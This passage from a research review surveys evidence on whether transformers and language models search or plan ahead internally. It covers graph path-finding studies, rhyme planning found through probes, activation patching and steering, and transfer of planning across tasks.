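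Random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps, and a model trained on them did badly on deeper problems. A six-layer model became almost perfect when its training graphs had an even spread of depths and useful shortcuts were removed. A model trained only on depths up to 12 also solved problems at depths 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

Saparov and colleagues found that the successful models build up a set of reachable nodes for each node. If the set for node 1 contains 3, and the set for 3 contains 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Merging sets can double how far they reach with each layer. The model then needs to pick a next node from which it can reach the goal. This is closer to search than the tree model's method because it works out where many routes lead.

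Path-finding became much harder for the models to learn as the graphs grew. With eight layers, the chance that training succeeded became tiny. Neither making the models bigger nor training them to write out a search step by step helped. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not produce robust search.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) later explained part of this difficulty in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers and 27 for three. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model towards a heuristic based on how many links each node has. Removing the graphs beyond the limit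 from the training data made standard transformers learn the algorithm too. According to Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, varied training problems should favour search, but evidently only if the network is large enough to carry it out.

A transformer's capacity to look ahead grows quickly with depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how to build a k-layer transformer that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is nine steps for six layers and 513 for twelve.

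The way language models are normally trained is another obstacle, as star graphs show. A star graph has several separate arms extending from a centre, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first node requires look-ahead. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the model sees the correct earlier nodes during training, so it can get each later one by looking up a single link. Almost all of the training therefore rewards looking up links. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) asks models for only the first node, so that their accuracy depends on how deep they can plan. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports nearly perfect scores on star graphs for a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state, so the transformer design isn't what prevents success.

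A network can find correct paths without search here too. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. The networks learned to represent the graph as a kind of map, and the researchers showed that a solver can find short paths on such a map by greedily choosing one node at a time. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes networks that memorised one fixed star graph and could then find new paths on it. If the stored graph is laid out like a map, the network may only need to go to the neighbour nearest the target.

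Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Saparov, correct the 2024 findings most directly in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They trained existing language models on logic problems built from graphs, starting with shallow problems and moving to deeper ones whenever a model reached 98% accuracy. The models had to give the next step of a proof with no written reasoning. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 98% on problems up to depth 256, while the same model stayed at about 45% when it got the same amount of training with the problems in no particular order.

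Larger models did do better this time. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the models' progress and estimated that models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters would level off at depths of 51, 82 and 235. With equal computing power, the 1.4-billion-parameter model also got further when it started from its existing trained weights (depth 63) than from random ones (depth 23). Training on these artificial problems also improved results on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, by up to 14.3 percentage points on one test of multi-step deduction.

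A model with far fewer than 256 layers can't reach depth 256 by taking one step per layer. It must combine steps in parallel, as the path-merging models do, or exploit some regularity in the problems. Its accuracy doesn't show which of these it does. The deepest problems also had only two branches. The model reached depth 128 on two-branch problems, but with the same computing power it reached depth 72 with three branches and 64 with four, so following two long branches is considerably easier for it than choosing among several.

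## Words planned ahead inside language models

Predicting most words in ordinary text takes far less look-ahead than solving a deep graph problem, because the preceding words narrow down the next one. Rhyming verse is an exception. If the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", a model that doesn't plan ahead might continue "He crunched it down and wiped his" and be left with no word that both fits the sentence and rhymes, and it can't go back and change the line. A model that selects "rabbit" before starting the second line (forward planning) can choose words that lead to it (backward planning).

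To test whether a model planned a couplet, researchers have to look for the rhyme inside the model before the model writes it. A good couplet doesn't prove planning, since a model with a large vocabulary can often find some rhyme at the last moment.

### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features contributed to each word, then tested the result by editing the original model's activations.

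Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that on the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

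The edit changed the last word and also removed the comparison from the line. In the original line, the "rabbit" features supported the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. The researchers could change the final word by making the edit at the line break, but not by making it at other tokens.

They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but makes sense and leads up to the new word.

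This is strong evidence that a plan existed and guided the writing. There is less evidence that the model evaluated the plan. Two candidate words were active at once, so the model represented more than one option, but nothing indicates that it worked out a line for each word and compared them. It may simply have favoured the word that goes better with carrots.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the model. The edits are better evidence than the tracing because they changed what the real model wrote.

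### Why a readable future is not a plan

Training a probe to predict later words would be much easier, but the probe could succeed without the model planning ahead. For example, if a model counting in twos has written 2, 4, 6, a probe can take the 6, add six and correctly predict 12, even if nothing in the model represents 12 yet.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the activations at a single token of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, to predict what the model would write two or more tokens later. At some layers, the predictions were more than 48% accurate. This is limited evidence of planning because written English is full of set phrases, and once a model has recognised the start of one, the rest can be predicted from its activations even if the model hasn't planned it.

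In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. These features included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes did better than chance, even on datasets they had not been trained on. Dong and colleagues define this kind of success as "response planning".

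However, a hard mathematics problem needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe could predict roughly how long the solution will be from the model's representation of the problem's difficulty. Probes also predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Models presumably don't plan to be wrong, so the probe must be detecting something else, such as how familiar the question is. The choice of animal in a story is a better candidate for a plan, but a probe can't show that the model uses this information to write the story.

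Information about later words inside a language model may not come from a plan. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for it. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will help predict later words, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with predicting the next word also happens to help with later ones.

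Training can produce pre-caching because it uses errors on later words to adjust the model's computation at earlier words too. Wu and colleagues blocked those adjustments in what they call myopic training, which improves each step only for its own prediction. If a model trained this way does much worse than a normal one, pre-caching must matter.

The first experiment used an artificial task that required planning ahead. The model received a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten and report the sum. A normal model computed the function for each number as it arrived and made almost no errors. When the sum was due 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

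Ordinary text gave a very different result. The table shows the prediction error for versions of GPT-2, a small early language model.

| Version of GPT-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words without preparing for later ones. For a model this small, breadcrumbs can explain most of what a probe might find. The gap grew with model size in a second set of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

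These figures are averages over all kinds of text, so a model could plan at the end of a line of verse without changing them much. Pre-caching also differs from planning, because the model in the artificial task stored information for a later calculation but didn't choose a future output and work towards it.

### The same information, used and unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for both kinds of evidence in the same models. They used open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

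The first experiments used probes to predict upcoming words. In ordinary text, the predictions got worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they were no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break could often predict it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes one token later, although that token is closer to the rhyme. By the standard of the earlier probing studies, all three models were planning at the line break.

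Ma and Rui then used activation patching. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the patched activations carried the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 completions, but from only five pairs of prompts.

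| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In 13 of the 14 models, patching the line break switched the rhyme at most 7% of the time. As they write, these models seem to use the last word of the first line directly, and use little or none of the rhyme information at the line break. This is direct evidence that a model can contain readable information about a future word without using it.

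Gemma 3 27B was the exception. Its rhyme depended on the last word up to about layer 30 and on the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what those heads copied switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the most effective layer.

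It is less certain what information the heads copy. They may copy a constraint on the line, that it must rhyme with "fright", or a plan for it, such as the choice of "night". Patching replaced one rhyme sound with another, and either kind of information would give that result.

### A sound or a word

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came closer to separating general planning from domain-specific heuristics. They studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To build a steering vector, they took a model's average activations on first lines with the target rhyme sound, subtracted its average on first lines with the original sound, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding this vector at a single token usually made the second line end in the target sound. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true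 joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

To check whether the whole line had changed to suit the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had planned the line around the rhyme, the remaining words should still suggest it. All the models chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, and steered lines suggested their new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines suggested theirs.

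Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Their measurements mostly agree with Ma and Rui's, but the two groups disagree about what steering at the last word of the first line proves. Steering there worked in every model, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Changing the activations at the last word may have the same effect as replacing that word. A model that doesn't plan would then rhyme with the new word too, so the change in rhyme alone isn't evidence of a plan.

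The fill-in test is better evidence because it shows that the coming rhyme affects the words before it. But a model could produce this effect without having picked a word, by using the earlier rhyme sound to favour phrases that often lead to words with that sound.

When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the choice between two rhyming words, "night" and "light", the effect was much weaker. They could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these models therefore seem to plan a rhyme sound more than a particular word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned particular words. The difference may be due to model size, as Maar and colleagues suspect, or to the much finer tools that Lindsey and colleagues used.

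Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, such as from "elephant" to "whale", and in all 23 models the article before the noun tended to change from "an" to "a". This could again be because steering changed how the model interpreted the question. They ran a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B. When asked how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. As a control, the researchers typed "is" themselves without steering, and the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have changed the number directly, as well as the verb. This example was favourable, though, as steering changed the number in only 9% of cases across the test questions whose answer was three.

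### When a model plans and when it improvises

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. A feature counts as a plan for a later token only if it points towards that token and suppressing it changes both the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed their test for planning. The model improvised a good rhyme: the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to". This result conflicts with the claim that planning is universal, but only if both studies use "planning" in the same sense. A model that keeps track of the rhyme sound could pass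 Maar and colleagues' tests and fail this one.

Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short Python exercises that the same model had solved. They found that it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They left the other 36 unclassified, often because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It was about to write a comma and then the instruction to sort by element 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and got the exercise wrong.

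Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" made it stop using the formula, and the researchers traced the plan back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. But what to find comes only after that word, and a language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words. The feature therefore couldn't have been planning this formula at "find". The edit probably disturbed something more general, and the same may be true of other cases that pass the test.

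Instruction training teaches a model to follow requests. The version of the model without it solved all 11 exercises where the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 where the instruction-trained version had planned. In the tetrahedral exercise, the version without instruction training had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula with the minus sign. When the minus-sign feature was suppressed, it wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction training improves the choice between plans and doesn't create the ability to plan. Their interpretation fits the data, but it rests on a handful of exercises.

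### False first steps

In theory, all language models should plan far ahead. The probability that a line starts with "His" is the total probability of all the complete lines that start with "His". To predict the first word perfectly, a model would have to account for how every possible line ends. Training on next words is in that sense training on whole sequences, so it's puzzling that researchers find such short plans.

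Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule. If I is the prompt and s is a possible continuation, then

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s).

Here P(s) is how likely the continuation is under the model in general, and P(I | s) is how well the prompt fits it. Yan and colleagues argue that human-written text differs slightly from text the model produces. A human prompt therefore leaves the model uncertain about which continuation fits, and its general tendencies, P(s), have more influence on the first few words. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more like its own text and the model settles on a plan. The opening words may belong to a plan it has since dropped.

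Yan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one experiment, the models produced long lists of guesses at people's heights. The activations at one point in the list predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable. But the models always chose the most probable token, which can make a long list fall into a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then be easy to predict from the pattern, as they are in counting by twos.

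In the other experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers with a certain average and had to continue the list. They then started again from the 64 numbers they had written themselves. If unfamiliar text causes false first steps, the first new number should be closer to the true average the second time. With a true average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original list and 9.4 after its own. But Llama's first number was significantly closer for only three of the seven averages tested, and significantly further away for two. Qwen showed no significant difference for any of the seven.

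The theory is reasonable, but these results support it only weakly. Continuing a list of random numbers requires no plan in the ordinary sense, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently. A simpler explanation for short plans is that a real model can't predict perfectly. Its capacity is limited, and looking further ahead improves its predictions very little in most text, as suggested by the finding that myopic training makes GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse.

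### How far the plans reach

The plans with good causal evidence span only a few tokens. A rhyme is about eight tokens away when the second line begins. In the sorting exercise, the "1" came 11 tokens after the earliest feature for it, and an article usually comes right before its noun. Only probes support the claims that models plan properties of a whole response, such as its length or main character.

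The plans found inside language models are also simple. A rhyme plan fixes one word, or perhaps just a sound, and the model produces the rest of the line as it normally would. Many different lines can lead to the rhyme, and a clumsy phrase rarely makes it impossible. In a Sokoban level or a long PDDL problem, each action changes which actions are possible next, so a planner has to track how the situation changes over many steps. The Sokoban network holds box routes up to 50 moves ahead in its activations. None of the language-model studies found anything comparable, and the models that solved PDDL problems with more than 200 steps reasoned in writing first.

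Current models may plan further ahead than the ones studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the open models in the rhyme experiments had at most 70 billion parameters. Signs of planning were generally stronger in larger models, and among the Gemma 3 models, only the largest showed planning at the line break. Rhyming couplets also can't reveal much longer plans, because only one line remains after the line break.

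## Whether one planning mechanism serves several tasks

A language model may choose a rhyme before it writes the line, write "an" because "accountant" will follow, and work out how to rearrange a stack of blocks. It could do all three with one planning mechanism or with three unrelated ones, and researchers can't tell which by studying each task separately. A shared mechanism would be stronger evidence of general planning ability, because a model that already uses it for several kinds of problem might also use it for a new kind.

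Four kinds of evidence could show that two tasks share a planning mechanism, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Transfer: training a model to plan in one task improves its planning in the other.
- Overlap: the same components matter in both tasks.
- Removal: taking those components out harms planning in both tasks but spares tasks that need no planning.
- Copying: a plan copied from the model's activations in one task changes its behaviour in the other as the plan would predict.

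A component that has nothing to do with planning can pass the weaker tests. For example, a feature that represents the word "accountant" helps the model choose "an" in a sentence about financial records, and it would also help in a couplet that ends with "accountant", so both tasks would share the feature. But the feature is also active when the model reads about accountants. Hanna and Ameisen report that the planning features they found appear to represent the planned word even when the model isn't planning. A removal test would reveal this if it included a task that uses the word without planning, such as defining it.

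A word feature could pass a careless copying test, because adding the feature makes the model more likely to write that word. A convincing test must show that the copied plan also changes the steps leading up to the goal.

Tasks that require no planning often share components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found an overlap of about 78% between the attention heads used to work out who receives something in a sentence and those used to name the colour of an object mentioned earlier. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between a symbolic task and one in ordinary language, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may have handled the answer rather than the evidence for it. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) reports that both the facts a head responds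 to and its effect on later components can change between tasks, so a shared head may also do different work in each.

### Small words that depend on later ones

Hanna and Ameisen made the most thorough comparison of planning tasks inside language models, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In three of their tasks, the model must choose a small grammatical word that agrees with a word it hasn't written yet.

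| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, which is easy because "a" is much more common. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models never wrote it. In the is/are task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they weren't failing because they didn't know the answer.

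Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to look for features representing the planned word before the model wrote it. They counted a feature as planning-related if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either made the planned word more likely or responded mainly to text containing it. To test these features, they set them to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly.

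Zeroing the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them made the models much better at it. Boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features had much effect where the right word was "a". This makes sense if a model writes "a" by default and needs the planned word only to override that default. The features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong word. When those models failed to write "an", far fewer of the planning features were active.

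Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. They boosted the planned-word features while holding all other features fixed, and this hurt as often as it helped. The planned word must therefore act largely through other features, including some that favour "a" or "an". An example like "there is 1 dog left" is also hard to explain by supposing that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word.

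The Spanish task gave weaker results. The features there responded to the English word for the answer, but English nouns have no grammatical gender that would help choose between "el" and "la".

### Couplets planned forward but not backward

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the same models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there.

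One test for planning was to weaken the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthen those for a different sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the next line changed too.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the earlier words in the altered lines had changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, it should have reached it more often from the altered lines, but it did so about equally often from both. They conclude that the models did little backward planning in couplets.

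Maar and colleagues found some backward planning in every model they tested, including models from the same Qwen-3 family. The two results may not conflict, because Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering before asking for the missing word. The model then had only the rest of the second line to work from, so even slight preparation for a rhyme could be detected. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering supplied the rhyme directly, which may have hidden any small contribution from the line's wording.

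In a few couplets, the largest model did have a feature for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen took features like this from the couplets and added them while the models continued children's stories. This is the closest anyone has come to a copying test between two kinds of writing. The models often wrote the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes prepared for it with a phrase such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations both contained the word and prepared for it while staying coherent. The result shows that a representation found in verse can guide a short phrase in prose, but not that the models reuse a procedure for making plans.

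### Why the abilities might be piecemeal

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one mechanism for all planning tasks. The successful circuits share a pattern in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust the words before it. But the details differ between tasks, and a model may plan in one task but not in another.

They suggest that this results from how language models learn. Preparing for a rhyme takes different knowledge from choosing an article, so a model has to learn backward planning separately for each. A small model can't learn everything, so it learns what most reduces its prediction error, and articles are far more common than couplets. Ordinary training also does little to encourage planning because, as with the star graphs, the training text supplies the correct "an" whatever the model predicted.

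This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiments don't rule out that the tasks share some components. Hanna and Ameisen did not remove the components behind one task and measure the damage to another. A model could choose its goals with a single mechanism and lack only the link that prepares for a rhyme. Such a model would also plan for articles but not for couplets. The evidence against a single complete circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence against any shared planning component.

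Maar and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Gemma 2 9B. They found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. Copying only those heads' activations from a steered run into a normal one recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model was planning the answer to a question, where a different head in a later layer seemed most important, so the two tasks appear to fail the overlap test. The study covered only a few examples in one model, but its results are consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion that the circuits have a similar structure but different components. Nainani and colleagues found planning in some of Gemma 2 2B's code but not in its rhyme, so planning depends on the task in that model too.

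### Early commitment without later correction

Different tasks might share a broader pattern even where the model uses different components for each. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer in its early layers and never corrects it. Attention heads carry the commitment through to the output, even when the answer is wrong. Jacopin looked for this pattern in rhyme completion and factual recall.

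In the rhyming task, the model received a four-line poem with its last word missing. In one poem, the third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for words with that rhyme and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the feature left the probability of "around" close to zero until it was added at the last token, when the probability jumped to 46%. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar jump.

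For the factual task, Jacopin took 89 pairs of questions that Llama answered correctly and swapped the subjects' activations within each pair. Swaps in the first four layers changed 22.5% of the answers, while swaps in the last four changed none. By then the model had already moved the information it needed elsewhere, so the answer was already fixed.

Rhyming and factual recall share this early commitment, but they mostly use different attention heads. Five heads in Llama were important for more than one rhyme, and none of them was among the ten most important for facts. The rhyming heads were also earlier in the network, at about 46% of its depth on average, compared with 80% for the factual heads. However, there were only four rhyming prompts, each with a different leading head, and one of those heads was also the one that most often led in factual recall.

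We can learn little about shared planning from this comparison. Recalling a fact doesn't require a plan, so a pattern that appears in both tasks can't be specific to planning. Jacopin accepts that the pattern may come from the way all transformers work, since each layer adds to what earlier layers computed and seldom reverses it. The rhyming result is also weak evidence of planning, because the token where adding a feature had an effect came right before the missing word. Adding a feature there changes the next word, but doesn't test whether the model had chosen that word several words earlier.

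Jacopin corrected the study in July 2026, after further experiments showed that the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes, had no causal role in these smaller models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found the same in 8,640 lines of verse. Changing the activations at the line break strongly affected the next word but had no effect by the end of the line. The models may choose each rhyme just before writing it, or they may plan in a way the tools did not detect. Larger models may also plan ahead even if these do not.

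### Transfer between planning domains

If all planning relied on a single ability, models that did well on one planning task should do well on the rest. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analysed language models' answers to eight kinds of planning question and found that two abilities explained them better than one. The first covered questions about which actions are possible, what they change and whether a plan is valid. The second covered questions about which situations are reachable and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. This roughly matches the difference between having a transition model and searching with it. But we can't identify mechanisms from test scores, and two abilities that vary separately between models could still share components within each model.

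Training experiments test transfer more directly. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, trained a small network to predict the effects of actions in nine planning domains, including Blocksworld, Ferry and Logistics. An existing language model, which they left unchanged, turned a description of the current state s and an action a into lists of numbers, h(s) and h(a). The small network T then predicted the numbers for the next state:

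ĥ(next state) = T(h(s), h(a)).

The system compared this prediction with 128 real states, one of which was the true next state. The table shows how often the true state was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Training data | True state in the top five |
|---|---|
| Other transitions from the same problems | 99.7% |
| Other problems in the same domain | 54.6% |
| The eight other domains | 9.2% |
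| One other domain | 6.6% |
| Chance | 3.9% |

Harder wrong options explain some of the drop between the first two rows. The drop to 9.2% for a new domain is a clear failure of transfer. The best transfer from one single domain to another was 22.3%, from Ferry to Logistics, which both involve moving things between places.

Shlomi and colleagues suggest two causes, which their experiments can't separate. The language model may represent states by their wording, which hides the pattern that picking up a block and boarding a car share. The small network may also have learned to distinguish actions in ways that apply in only one domain.

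They did show that the representation limits performance on new problems within a domain. When they replaced the language model's numbers with simple counts of short letter sequences, the score in three domains rose from 56.8% to 79.4%. An action changes only a few facts in a long description, and one of the language models they used produced almost identical numbers for consecutive states. Listing the same facts in a different order changed those numbers more than an action did. This experiment did not cover new domains, so it doesn't show that a better representation would fix transfer to them.

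The network only predicts one step, and any search has to happen outside it, so the failure also doesn't show that planning can't transfer. A model could use the same search across domains and still need a separate transition model for each, and this experiment would not detect the shared search.

Belcamino and colleagues, whose small language model wrote whole plans but solved no problems in new domains, also trained a version with reinforcement learning. Their results are relevant to the suggestion that such training creates more pressure to plan. Each plan received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if it was valid but didn't reach the goal, and -0.1 if it broke a rule. In familiar domains, this training worked about as well as ordinary training with half as many passes through the data, but it didn't help in new ones. However, the model had already learned from example plans before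 the reinforcement learning began.

### From office work to software

Transfer can also succeed for reasons other than planning. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks. The tasks required several tools for handling documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, typically over 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

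The researchers studied 77 software tasks that the model solved only after training. The overall scores imply that it solved about 35 others only before training. This difference is too large to be luck in individual tasks, but the study covers only one training run.

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the improvement to better "goal-directed execution", which they divide into choosing the right immediate goals, keeping track of the situation, remembering the wider requirements and checking the results. In one task, the model had to replace some old functions. Before training, it checked that the new functions were available but didn't look for code that still called the old ones. After training, it searched for those calls, updated them and ran a check.

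The broader statistics also suggest more careful work:

| Measure on software tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Retrieved information that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

The largest and clearest change is in testing, which doesn't require better planning. A model can learn to run a test before it finishes without getting better at predicting the consequences of its actions. Ritchie and colleagues say that exploration, persistence, instruction following and tool use may also explain part of the gain. The model also first imitated 3,000 successful office runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have picked up that model's working habits. The researchers make no claim about internal mechanisms and did not compare office training with an equal amount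 of software training.

Adding a single steering vector can also improve performance in several domains. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted one on mathematics, and it also improved performance on logic questions and coding problems in four small models. The gains in coding were between 1.5 and 3 percentage points. This evidence is more specific than transfer from training, because the same change to the activations helps in each domain. But the vector might make the models work more carefully in general, and nobody tested whether it affects planning in particular.

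### Larger models and reasoning models

Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion comes from one family of fairly small models on simple tasks, and their explanation gives reasons to expect different results from larger models. A larger model has room to learn more kinds of planning. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan, because it makes a model continue from its own words, so a badly chosen "a" can spoil the rest of the sentence. However, a large model could plan more by learning more separate circuits, without sharing one mechanism across tasks.

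There is good evidence that large models share components between related tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of the question and measured the effect on every other task.

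Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. For formal reasoning, which included arithmetic, logic and computer code, the drops were 32.0 and 3.0 points. Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could have produced the grouping, but GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, did not show separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

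Testing for a shared planning mechanism requires this kind of removal test, but planning wasn't one of the four domains, and every task asked only for the next piece of text. The results show that large models don't build a separate circuit for every task, but they leave open whether planning problems would form their own group or divide among the existing ones.

Studies of planning in larger models have mostly covered one task each. Ma and Rui, for instance, did not test whether the five attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 3 27B are also involved in other kinds of planning.

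No one appears to have published a direct test of shared planning components in a reasoning model, either by removing them or by copying them. In the closest experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues studied QwQ-32B on renamed Blocksworld problems. As the model reasoned, its representations of an action under different names became more like each other and more like its representations of that action in ordinary Blocksworld. Replacing the representation for a particular name with an averaged one often caused little loss of accuracy.

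QwQ-32B therefore represents an action partly by its role in the problem, as a shared planner would need to do. But all the problems used Blocksworld rules, so the experiment shows reuse across different names, not across domains. The researchers also copied only the meanings of individual actions, not a plan.

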